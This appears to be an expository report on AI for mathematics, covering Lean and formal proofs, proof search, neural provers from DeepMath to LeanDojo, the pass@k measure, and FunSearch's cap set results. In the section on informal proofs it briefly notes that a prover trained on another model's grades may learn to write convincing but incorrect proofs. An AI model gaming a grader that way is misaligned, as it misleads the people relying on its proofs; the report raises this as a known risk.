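# AI for Mathematics: History, Benchmarks and the Path to Research-Level Proofs

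## Proofs a computer can check, and what a learning system adds

AI for mathematics is the use of machine learning to prove theorems and to find new mathematics, such as counterexamples and conjectures (unproved statements that mathematicians suspect are true). Computers have proved theorems since the 1950s, and researchers began using neural networks for this work around 2016. Ju and Dong's *AI for Mathematics* (2026) divides the field into systems that handle one kind of problem, such as plane geometry, and general-purpose models that can attempt any branch of mathematics. By October 2026 AI was producing research mathematics in large quantities. That month OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 45 percent of them came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026),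 a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

### Informal and formal proofs

Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, in ordinary prose and symbols, for other mathematicians to read. For example, an even number times any whole number m is even, because an even number has the form 2k, and m × 2k = 2 × (mk). Most readers accept this at once, supplying the unstated step that the factors of a product can be reordered and regrouped. Proofs in research papers leave out far more, and only a reader who knows the field can fill the gaps.

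A formal proof spells out every step in a precise language so that a program can check it. Software for writing and checking such proofs is called a proof assistant, and the main examples in this report are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). According to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026), Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and the current generation, Lean 4, came out in September 2023.

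Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type. In programming, a type is a kind of data, such as "natural number" for the number 7. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that in Lean the statement "ρ is less than 1" is also a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof that 0 ≤ n for every natural number n is therefore a function that takes any n and returns evidence that 0 ≤ n. To check a proof, Lean only has to confirm that its type is the statement being proved, which is a mechanical task.

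A small part of Lean, the kernel, does that work and determines whether a proof is accepted. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) notes that Lean's developers keep the kernel small so that people can audit it. The kernel applies rules of logic and has very little mathematics built in. When it accepts a proof, this shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, of which Lean's main library needs three. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

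### One theorem, goal by goal

Most people use tactics, commands that turn the current goal into simpler goals, rather than writing out the full expression by hand. The theorem below is adapted from an example in *Tactics*, a chapter of Lean's official tutorial. Given a proof `ha` of statement a and a proof `hb` of statement b, the theorem is that "a and b and a" holds. The symbol ∧ means "and", and Lean reads `a ∧ b ∧ a` as `a ∧ (b ∧ a)`.

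```
theorem sandwich (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro
  exact ha
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

The rule `And.intro` combines a proof of x and a proof of y into a proof of x ∧ y. The tactic `apply` matches the rule's conclusion against the goal and leaves the rule's premises as new goals. The tactic `exact` closes a goal with a proof that is already available.

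| Tactic | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| (start) | `a ∧ b ∧ a` |
| `apply And.intro` | `a`, and `b ∧ a` |
| `exact ha` | `b ∧ a` |
| `apply And.intro` | `b`, and `a` |
| `exact hb` | `a` |
| `exact ha` | none |

The five commands have assembled a proof term, `⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩`, a pair whose second half is another pair. The kernel checks this term and ignores the commands that produced it. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic can therefore at worst cause a confusing error message, not a wrong proof. If the second line had been `exact hb`, Lean would have rejected it immediately, since `hb` proves b and the goal was a. A program searching for a proof gets the same immediate feedback. *FATE* (2025), which presents a set of algebra test problems, reports that almost all provers that use language models write their formal proofs as tactics.

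The rule `And.intro` was already available, and real proofs rely far more heavily on earlier results. In Lean, most of these results are in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers maintain and human experts review. In September 2026 it held more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, according to *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026). *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) puts its size at over two million lines of code, which cover most of undergraduate mathematics, much of graduate mathematics and some research topics.

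### The size of the search

Checking the five commands above is easy, but finding them requires a search. If a prover has b possible steps at each stage and the proof takes d stages, there are b^d sequences to consider.

If b is 10, there are 10^10 candidate proofs of 10 steps, and a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in under three hours. There are 10^20 candidates of 20 steps, which would take the same computer about three million years.

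Ten options per step is a low estimate. The tactic `apply` can name any theorem in the library, so with 285,000 theorems even three steps allow about 2 × 10^16 sequences. Lean can reject most of these quickly, because the conclusion of a random theorem rarely matches the goal. Its `exact?` command searches the library for a single theorem that completes the proof. Searches for longer proofs are harder to prune. Some steps also have infinitely many options. For example, to prove that some x satisfies x + 2 = 8, a prover may have to supply the number itself.

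### Symbolic provers before 2016

Early programs narrowed the search with rules that people had written. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) described the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic and is regarded by many people as the first AI program. The best-known success came on October 10, 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture after searching for about eight days on one processor. Herbert Robbins had conjectured in the 1930s that a simpler equation could replace one of the axioms of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not".

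In *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, McCune (1996) used the proof found by EQP to guide a second prover, Otter, to a fully detailed version. A very simple program then checked every step, so readers did not have to trust EQP. Lean also separates search from checking, which allows the search to be as complicated as necessary, provided that the checker is simple.

EQP worked only with equations. To bring automatic provers to the rest of mathematics, researchers built "hammers", tools that pass a goal from a proof assistant to outside provers. A hammer first picks known theorems that are likely to help, a task called premise selection. It then translates these theorems and the goal into a language the provers accept. If a prover finds a proof, the hammer rebuilds it inside the proof assistant.

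This worked rather well on existing libraries. *Hammering towards QED*, a 2016 survey by Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues, quotes a report that automatic procedures could prove 40 percent of the theorems in the library of the proof assistant Mizar and 47 percent of those in the libraries of another, HOL Light. But library theorems are often small steps. *HybridProver* (2025) observes that Sledgehammer, the hammer for Isabelle, is good at short proofs but weak at induction. Induction, which means proving the first case and then showing that each case implies the next, is one of the most common ways to prove something about all whole numbers. Blanchette and colleagues judged that premise selection still lagged behind mathematicians. Ju and Dong say symbolic methods stalled because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

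### What a learning system adds

A learning system reduces b in the formula b^d. If a model ranks the possible steps well enough that a right one is always among its top three, a search limited to those three has 3^20 candidates for a 20-step proof, or about 3.5 billion. The computer that needed three million years would then need about an hour.

Premise selection is a small-scale example of this idea. In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network that turns the current goal and each theorem available at that point into a list of numbers. The selector returns the theorems whose lists are most similar to the goal's, usually in about a second. Their hammer for Lean solved 21 percent more goals with this selector than with earlier ones.

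Most later systems use a language model, a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting repeatedly. Programs and Lean proofs are also text, so a model can learn to write them the same way. It normally picks each continuation at random from the likely ones, so two attempts at the same problem can be quite different.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make rewarded actions more likely. For formal proofs, the proof assistant can supply the reward, for instance 1 if its kernel accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. In expert iteration, a simpler training loop, the model searches for proofs and is then trained on the ones the kernel accepts.

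### Formal and informal routes

A developer can have a model write formal proofs, which a kernel checks, or informal ones, which people or other models have to judge. This choice affects nearly everything else about the system.

Formal proofs are easy to check by computer, so a system can write a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes without a mathematician reading any of them. Fluent writing does not help an attempt pass. Writing a formal proof is harder than checking it. Zhu and colleagues describe the need to spell out seemingly obvious inferences "in painful detail", and at the most basic level the user must also name every earlier result that a step relies on.

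*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) endorses Buzzard's argument that Lean's language can already express essentially any mathematics that people would want to formalize, so the language is probably not the limit. Lean's library, Mathlib, does have gaps. According to the Xena post, it lacks some of the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, and formalizing the statement alone took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Large proofs can also be hard to check. The AI company Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines of code. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and he could check that the code compiled only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

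Informal proofs avoid these drawbacks. A model can write in the style of the papers and textbooks it learned from, in any branch of mathematics, whether or not Mathlib has the definitions. A mathematician can read the result and perhaps learn something. But it is hard to tell whether the proof is right. A single sign error led to the retraction of three papers from OpenAI's October release, none of which had Lean code. Expert readers are scarce and slow. A second model can grade proofs quickly, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first. If its grades are used as the training reward, the first model may learn to write proofs that look convincing whether or not they are correct.

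The two routes moved closer together in 2026, because models became good at autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a formal language. A system can now look for a proof in prose and have it checked formally afterwards. Taylor, a mathematician who calls himself probably the worst student in his Lean class, began trying autoformalization with a collaborator in February 2026, and within a month they had two of their joint papers in Lean. The code was poor at first but improved a great deal over the next nine months. Taylor still checks that the formal versions match his papers, and thinks about ten hours of classes taught him enough Lean to do so.

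### Counting attempts: pass@k

A success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. If a model has a 90 percent chance of choosing a right step at each of 20 stages, and one wrong step ruins the proof, a single attempt succeeds about 12 percent of the time. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 90 percent.

Researchers state that number in a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts and see whether any works, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made a larger number of attempts, n, counted the c that succeeded, and computed

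pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Averaging the result over all the problems in a test gives the score.

If c = 2 of n = 10 attempts succeeded and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group of k contains a success, so the estimate is 1.

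Chen and colleagues show that calculating the chance of at least one success in five attempts directly from the observed success rate gives a biased estimate, which is too low on average. For example, two successes in ten attempts give an observed rate of 0.2 and an estimate of 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, or about 0.67. The observed rate is sometimes above the true rate and sometimes below it, and these errors do not cancel when one minus the rate is raised to the fifth power.

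The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, can greatly change a model's score. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested, was a language model trained further on computer code. It solved 28.8 percent of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2 percent with 100.

The higher figure applies only if there is a way to pick out the attempt that worked. The researchers compared two ways of choosing among 100 attempts by a version of Codex with extra training. The model solved 77.5 percent of the problems when they chose an attempt that passed the tests supplied with each problem, and 44.5 percent when they chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability. In formal mathematics the kernel takes the place of the tests, so a high pass@100 does yield proofs, but with informal proofs someone still has to find a correct one among the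 hundred.

The formula is also valid only if the attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. When a prover uses Lean's error message to correct its proof, the correction depends on the earlier attempt, so counting it as one of the n attempts would misstate the prover's chance of success.

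## Neural networks learn to guide provers, 2016–2023

The first neural networks in theorem proving only chose premises for a symbolic prover, which then searched for the proof. By 2020 a language model was writing the proof steps, and by 2022 provers were learning mostly from proofs they had found themselves. Researchers tested these systems on different libraries and with different search budgets, so a higher percentage of theorems proved does not always mean a better prover.

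### Premise selection with DeepMath

*DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) was the first work to apply deep learning to theorem proving on a large scale. Its networks selected premises from the 57,917 theorems in the library of the proof assistant Mizar, and E, a symbolic prover, used those premises to search for a proof. Earlier premise selectors compared statements using hand-designed features, such as shared symbols. DeepMath's first network instead read each statement as a string of characters. It converted the conjecture and a candidate premise into separate lists of numbers, which a small network used to estimate the probability that the premise would help.

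Rare symbols were a problem, since 60 percent of the words in the library occurred fewer than ten times. The researchers therefore built a second network that represented each symbol by the numbers the first network had computed for its definition. Random theorems are usually obviously irrelevant, so the researchers also added training examples of irrelevant premises that the network had mistakenly ranked highly. Adding these examples doubled the number of theorems that E could prove from the top 16 premises.

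For the test, E received the top 16 premises, then 32, and so on up to 1,024, with a time limit of about 90 seconds. With premises chosen by the best combination of networks, E proved 67.9 percent of 2,742 theorems. The older method, which looks up the most similar earlier theorems, reached 65.1 percent. The gap was wider with only 16 premises, at 30.5 against 24.6 percent. The test was easy for both methods because it contained only theorems that automatic provers had already proved from some set of premises. One network and the older method together covered 74 percent, because each led to proofs of some theorems that the other missed.

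### Networks that run the search

*Holophrasm* (Whalen, 2016) used neural networks to control the whole proof search in Metamath, a proof assistant with a single kind of step. In each step, the user picks a known theorem and substitutes expressions for its variables so that its conclusion matches the goal. The theorem's hypotheses then become the new goals.

Matching can leave some variables undetermined. Suppose the goal is 2 + 2 = 4 and the chosen theorem is that A = B and B = C imply A = C. Matching gives A = 2 + 2 and C = 4, but the prover has to choose a useful expression for B, such as 3 + 1.

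Holophrasm had one network to rank theorems, another to write the missing expressions, and a third to estimate whether a goal was provable. Its search balanced promising branches against branches it had rarely visited. A step is useful only if all of its new goals can be proved, so the search always continued with the least promising goal. Holophrasm proved 388 of 2,720 test theorems, or 14.3 percent. Whalen made several attempts per theorem, each limited to 10,000 passes through the tree or five minutes. Half of the successful proofs took 17 passes or fewer, so nearly all of the search effort went to theorems that the system never proved.

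Three years later, *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version of the proof assistant HOL Light that a learning program could control. It came with 29,462 theorems, many of them from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Its prover, DeepHOL, ranked 41 tactics and the theorems to use with them. DeepHOL could not write new expressions, so it could not have supplied the 3 + 1 above. It searched breadth-first, expanding every open goal at one depth before going deeper.

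DeepHOL first learned to imitate human proofs, and the best imitation model proved 32.7 percent of 3,225 validation theorems. The researchers then trained it in a reinforcement learning loop. In each round, DeepHOL attempted 2,000 training theorems, with a limit of 100 proof states and 300 seconds per search. The successful proofs became new training examples after the researchers removed premises that the tactics did not need. The best model from this loop proved 38.9 percent of the validation theorems. Developers use validation theorems to compare versions of a system, so these results may slightly overstate DeepHOL's performance. HOL Light's built-in automatic prover proved 6.1 percent without help in choosing premises.

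### GPT-f and best-first search

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) replaced the three networks of earlier Metamath provers with one language model. The system, GPT-f, learned from text in which each goal was followed by the next step from a human proof. Given a new goal, it writes a complete step as text, including the expressions to substitute, such as 3 + 1.

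A model that writes one step at a time still needs a search to put the steps together. GPT-f keeps a queue of open goals, which at first contains only the theorem. It then repeats the following:

1. Take the goal with the highest score from the queue.
2. Sample 32 possible steps for it from the language model.
3. Discard the steps that the proof checker rejects.
4. Add the new goals from the remaining steps to the queue, and stop if the proof is complete or the budget has run out.

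A goal's score is its cumulative log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of all the steps that led to it. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the search, called best-first search, expands the goal whose whole path has the highest probability under the model.

In the example below, the model gives probability 0.6 to a step that leads from the theorem to goal A, and 0.3 to a step that leads to goal B. The checker rejects the model's other suggestions. The scores are natural logarithms, for example ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51.

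| Expansion | Goal expanded | New goals, with step probability | Queue afterwards, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | theorem | A (0.6), B (0.3) | A −0.51, B −1.20 |
| 2 | A | A1 (0.4), A2 (0.2) | B −1.20, A1 −1.43, A2 −2.12 |
| 3 | B | B1 (0.9) | B1 −1.31, A1 −1.43, A2 −2.12 |
| 4 | B1 | none, because the step closes B1 | proof found |

The score of A1 is ln 0.6 + ln 0.4 ≈ −1.43. That is below the score of B, so the search switches to B and finds the proof there. A program that always continued from its latest goal would have stayed with A.

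A weakness of this scoring rule is that every extra step lowers the score. If each of ten steps has probability 0.5, the whole path has a probability of about 0.001, and the search expands every higher-scoring goal first. It therefore tends to reach long proofs last, even when each step is fairly obvious.

To correct for this, Polu and Sutskever trained a value function, which estimates the probability that a goal can be proved. They trained it on data from GPT-f's own searches, which had found proofs for some goals but not others. If a step produces several goals, their combined value is the product of the individual estimates. In the example, a value function that gave 0.2 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.8 to B1 would send the search straight to B and save one expansion.

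GPT-f initially proved 42.6 percent of validation theorems, using four searches per theorem and 128 expansions per search. Two rounds of retraining on its own proofs raised this to 43.2 percent without a value function and 47.2 percent with one. Training on general and mathematical text before the Metamath proofs helped more. A model of the same size without this pretraining proved only 31.6 percent.

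In the final test, GPT-f proved 56.2 percent of about 1,000 theorems, while the previous best system for Metamath had reached 21.2 percent. GPT-f had 32 searches per theorem, each with up to 256 expansions of 32 samples, for a maximum of 262,144 sampled steps. Increasing the number of searches from two to 32 raised its validation score from 42.9 to 56.5 percent. GPT-f also found shorter proofs of known theorems, and Metamath's maintainers accepted 23 of them into the library. As far as Polu and Sutskever could establish, no deep learning system had contributed to a library of formal mathematics before.

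### Expert iteration

Game-playing programs can improve by playing against themselves, because an opponent of equal strength always provides a game at the right level. A prover has no opponent, and if a theorem is much too hard, every search fails and the prover learns nothing. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the opponent with a large set of statements of varied difficulty, which did not need to come with proofs. Proving the easy ones would teach the model enough to prove harder ones.

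They adapted GPT-f to Lean and trained it by expert iteration, as follows:

1. Train a base model on human proof steps from Mathlib.
2. Use the current model to run at least one proof search for every statement in the set.
3. Keep the successful searches. Extract the steps of each proof, and record every goal visited, with the length of its proof or a label for "not proved".
4. Combine this data with that of all earlier rounds and with the human proofs, and remove duplicates.
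5. Train the base model on the combined data to get the next model, and return to step 2.

Each round starts from the base model, not the latest one. A value function trained on the recorded goals predicts proof length, so the search favors goals likely to have short proofs.

After eight rounds on Mathlib's training theorems, the model proved 62.6 percent of other Mathlib theorems with a single search each, up from 56.3 percent. The average proof of a training theorem had shrunk from 4.8 steps to 4.0. By then the model had generated over 90 percent of its training data.

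This could have resulted from making more attempts. To check, the researchers ran the same searches without retraining the model in between. They used 5,600 computer-generated inequalities at seven levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, where the model started with no example proofs, expert iteration eventually solved 6 of 800 problems, and the searches without retraining solved none.

The gains on competition mathematics were modest. The researchers wrote 327 textbook exercises in Lean by hand and added them to the set, and the model eventually solved 100 of them. They then tested it on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a collection of formal statements of school competition problems. With 64 searches per problem, each with 512 expansions of 8 tactics, it solved 36.6 percent, up from 33.6 percent before expert iteration. The full training run was shared among many A100 data-center chips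 and would have taken about 2,000 days on one.

### HyperTree Proof Search

When one step produces several goals, GPT-f gives them all the same score and expands them one after another. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, instead adapted the search of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero follows one line of play at a time and can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies. A prover cannot ignore any subgoal, because the proof fails if a single one remains open. HyperTree Proof Search therefore follows all the subgoals of a tactic at once. It repeats three stages:

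1. **Selection.** Starting from the theorem, choose a tactic for each goal, then one for each of its subgoals, until every branch ends in a solved goal or one that the search has not expanded.
2. **Expansion.** Ask the language model for tactics for those unexpanded goals, and run them in the proof assistant.
3. **Back-propagation.** Give each end goal a value: 1 if it is solved, 0 if every tactic failed, and otherwise the estimate of a trained "critic". Pass the values up the tree, giving each goal the product of the values of its subgoals.

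For example, suppose a tactic leaves two subgoals, which the critic values at 0.9 and 0.2. The goal above them then gets a value of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and a rival tactic with one subgoal at 0.5 looks better. If the search visits the first tactic again and solves the harder subgoal, that visit gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The search averages over all visits, so the first tactic's value becomes (0.18 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.54, slightly ahead of its rival. Multiplying the values treats the subgoals as independent, a simplification that Lample and colleagues accept. The selection stage also takes into account the probability the language model gives each tactic and how often the search has tried it.

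Training was continuous. While some machines searched for proofs, others trained on the results and regularly sent out new versions of the model.

With 64 searches per problem, the best model solved 41.0 percent of the miniF2F test problems. Unlike GPT-f, it had practiced on miniF2F's validation problems, so the fairest comparison is with a version that practiced on the same 327 exercises as GPT-f. That version solved 40.6 percent, against GPT-f's 36.6 percent, and took somewhat less computing to train. The search method may not explain all of the improvement, because the model also learned from computer-generated theorems. Without those, the best model's score fell to 38.5 percent.

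With 32 searches per theorem, Lample and colleagues' system proved 72.4 percent of the Metamath test theorems, compared with 56.2 percent for GPT-f. They give more prominence to two higher figures, 82.6 percent for Metamath and 58.6 percent for miniF2F. Those figures count every theorem the system solved at least once while training on the same statements, so they are not comparable with test scores.

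### Learning from informal mathematics

All these provers had little formal mathematics to learn from. The Archive of Formal Proofs, one of the largest libraries for Isabelle, took up only 180 megabytes. Informal mathematics was plentiful, so Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model could translate it into formal language. They showed Codex, a model for computer code, a few example translations and had it state 150 competition problems in Isabelle. They inspected the translations themselves and judged 38 (25.3 percent) to be perfect.

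Most of the errors concerned definitions. Given a problem about a "linear function", Codex wrote `linear f` as if the term already had that meaning in Isabelle. When the prompt included a related problem that explained what a line is, Codex translated the original problem correctly.

The researchers then had Codex translate 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the results were valid Isabelle statements. They used these for expert iteration with the prover from *Thor* (2022), which combines a language model with Isabelle's hammer, Sledgehammer. It proved 782 of the statements in the first round and 1,011 in the second. Its score on the miniF2F test problems rose from 29.9 to 35.2 percent. The proof searches on the translated statements took 3,200 hours on Google's TPU chips, and the miniF2F evaluations another 480.

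Such unreliable translations still helped because training, unlike checking a particular theorem, does not require a faithful translation. A mistranslated problem is a different problem, and if the prover solves it, the proof is still correct and worth learning from. At worst, the mistake makes the problem trivial or impossible.

Wu and colleagues translated only statements, but *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) also used informal proofs. First, a person or a language model drafts an informal proof. Codex then turns the draft into a formal sketch, which states the intermediate claims in Isabelle but leaves out their proofs. Finally, an automatic prover tries to fill each gap.

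One example is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The informal proof starts from (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0. Multiplying by 28 gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0, and since 25/28 is less than 1, the claim follows. The sketch states these steps as separate claims, each small enough for Sledgehammer or a standard tactic to prove.

With 100 calls to Codex per problem, the method solved 39.3 percent of the miniF2F test problems from human drafts and 38.9 percent from drafts by Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text. The automatic prover alone, which tried 11 standard tactics for up to 10 seconds each and then Sledgehammer for up to 120 seconds, solved 20.9 percent. When Codex wrote sketches without seeing any informal proof, the method still solved 34.0 percent, so most of the gain came from breaking problems into smaller claims.

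| System | Proof assistant | miniF2F test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer with 11 tactics | Isabelle | 20.9% |
| *Thor* | Isabelle | 29.9% |
| The same prover after training on autoformalized problems | Isabelle | 35.2% |
| Draft, Sketch, and Prove with human drafts | Isabelle | 39.3% |
| GPT-f after expert iteration | Lean | 36.6% |
| HyperTree Proof Search | Lean | 41.0% |

Jiang and colleagues warn against comparing results across proof assistants, because Lean and Isabelle have different tactics and automation.

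### Retrieval from the library

Language models were also poor at choosing the right theorem. *Thor* found that a model's proof steps advanced the proof 28.2 percent of the time when they used no premises, but 1.9 percent of the time when they required choosing premises. A model cannot memorize a whole library, and the library is far too long to include in the model's input. *Thor* therefore let the model pass steps that required premises to Sledgehammer.

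In *LeanDojo* (2023), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues combined premise selection with a language model that writes tactics. LeanDojo is an open-source tool that extracts training data from Lean and lets a program run tactics there. Before each tactic, the prover built on it, ReProver, uses one network to compare the current goal with the available theorems and pick the closest ones. A language model then uses the goal and those theorems to write a tactic, and best-first search combines the tactics into a proof.

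The first network selects theorems, much as DeepMath's does, but passes them to a language model instead of a symbolic prover. This lets the prover use theorems that were not in its training data, if the lookup finds them, which is useful with a library such as Mathlib that keeps growing.

### What was missing, and what lasted

In 2022 Polu and colleagues thought their models' main limitation was that they could not chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. The models could propose intermediate claims, but these were usually shallow and changed the structure of a proof little. Wu and colleagues pointed out that language models could also handle only a few thousand words at a time, too few to formalize a whole theory with its definitions.

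Search also kept the models small, because each proof attempt called the model hundreds of times or more. Polu and colleagues found that many attempts with a small model often beat fewer attempts with a larger one. Jiang and colleagues instead made far fewer calls to models that had up to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas GPT-f had 774 million.

Many later systems also relied on larger models and less search. *CombiBench* (2025) describes models, such as Kimina-Prover, that write the entire formal proof at once instead of searching step by step. Most search-based provers still used best-first search, as GPT-f did, in 2024, according to *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024). In 2025 the strongest of them was BFS-Prover, which is named after the method. Researchers also still study tree search in the style of AlphaZero, and *Reap* (November 2026) applies Monte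 Carlo proof search with a small model.

Expert iteration needs only a way to generate proofs and a way to check them, so it works with or without a step-by-step search. *FormalML* (2025) reports applying it to two provers that write whole proofs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2. The researchers generated eight candidate proofs for each of about 88,000 problems and trained the provers on the correct ones. A single round substantially improved the provers' success rate on goals from machine learning theory, especially when they had only one attempt per goal.

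Autoformalization became a research field of its own. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) surveys it. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's 2024 Olympiad system, combined autoformalization with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. Retrieval is also still used, for example in the 2025 hammer for Lean by Zhu and colleagues, and LeanDojo has a successor, *LeanDojo-v2* (2026).

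## Searching for examples and conjectures, 2021–2025

Between 2021 and 2025, some researchers used machine learning to find statements worth proving, or to find mathematical objects directly. Searching for an object, such as a large set or a counterexample, instead of a proof is called construction search.

### A pattern in knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that are the same for any two equivalent knots. Some invariants come from algebra, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural shape with a volume and lengths. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected that the two kinds were related in a way nobody had noticed.

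They explain their method with polyhedra, solids with flat faces. Suppose a network learns to predict a polyhedron's number of faces from its number of vertices, number of edges, volume and surface area. By Euler's formula, faces = edges − vertices + 2, so good predictions are possible, and they should depend only on the vertices and edges. A technique called attribution can reveal this by measuring how much the network's error changes when each input changes slightly, averaged over the whole dataset.

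For knots, the researchers trained a small network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right for 78 percent of knots outside its training data, against a baseline of 25 percent, and was never off by more than 2. Attribution identified three numbers as important, all describing the cusp, the region of space next to the knot. A new network given only these three numbers did just as well.

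The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope, and found that a straight-line formula based on it was also 78 percent accurate. They conjectured that for every hyperbolic knot K

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The mathematicians built counterexamples from braids of a particular form. They repaired the statement with the injectivity radius, inj, a measure of how narrow the space around the knot becomes, which attribution had also ranked highly. They proved that, for some constant c,

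|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

The network showed that a relationship probably existed and which measurements to look at. People thought of the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. Ju and Dong conclude that this method is only slightly automated and requires expertise in both mathematics and machine learning. It also requires a large dataset. If a network cannot predict one quantity from another, the two may still be related by a pattern too complicated for it to learn.

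The approach did spread. Ju and Dong describe a later project in which researchers trained a simple classifier on elliptic curves, a central object of number theory. While trying to explain why the classifier worked so well, the researchers found an unexpected oscillating pattern, now called murmurations, which mathematicians have since studied in depth.

### The cap set problem

Many open problems involve finding the largest or smallest object of some kind. A program can often score a candidate in seconds, so a computer can try huge numbers of them. In one of the first such projects, according to Ju and Dong, a researcher wrote graphs as strings of 0s and 1s and used reinforcement learning to find counterexamples to conjectures about them.

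The cap set problem is a good example. It concerns lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, added coordinate by coordinate modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 with this arithmetic are called the field with three elements. A cap set is a set of these lists, or points, in which no three different points add up to zero. Geometrically, no three points lie on a line, where a line may leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the other. For example, (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) form a line because both coordinates add up to 3, which is 0 modulo 3.

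In two dimensions there are nine points. The four marked X below are a cap set:

```
2   .  .  .
1   X  X  .
0   X  X  .
    0  1  2
```

Any three of these points sum to (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) or (2,2), never to (0,0). Any fifth point would put three points on a line. For instance, (2,2) is on a line with (0,0) and (1,1).

Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to dimension six, where it is 112. Dimension eight has 6,561 points, far too many to check every possible set.

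### How FunSearch works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for a program that builds a mathematical object. For cap sets, the researchers wrote most of the program, which goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. FunSearch only had to improve the function that assigns the priorities.

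The starting function gives every point the same priority. If the program breaks ties in dictionary order, it finds the four-point set above in two dimensions. In eight dimensions it finds the 2⁸ = 256 points that contain only 0s and 1s. FunSearch then repeats the following loop:

1. Choose one of several separate populations of programs, called islands, and take two programs from it, favoring high scores and short code.
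2. Show both to a language model, the worse one first, and have it write the next version.
3. Run the new version and score it by the size of the cap set it builds. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or builds an invalid set.
4. Otherwise, add it to the same island.
5. Every four hours, delete all programs on the worse half of the islands. Restart each of these islands with the best program from a surviving one.

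The islands are meant to keep the search from getting stuck on a program that every small change makes worse. The language model was an ordinary code-writing model with no extra training on the problem. Most of its roughly one million suggestions could be useless without harming the search, because the evaluator removed the bad ones.

In dimension eight, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. Because the result was a short program and not just a list of points, the researchers could read it and simplify it by hand into an explicit description of the set.

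Reading the code also helped the researchers with a harder question, how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. If the largest cap set in dimension n has size s, the growth rate is the value that s^(1/n) approaches as n increases. The four-point set shows that the rate is at least 4^(1/2) = 2, and the 512-point set shows that it is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.18. The previous best lower bound, 2.2180, came from recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found a recipe that raised it to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the program treated certain groups of three coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to recipes with this symmetry, and the bound rose to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years, though the best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

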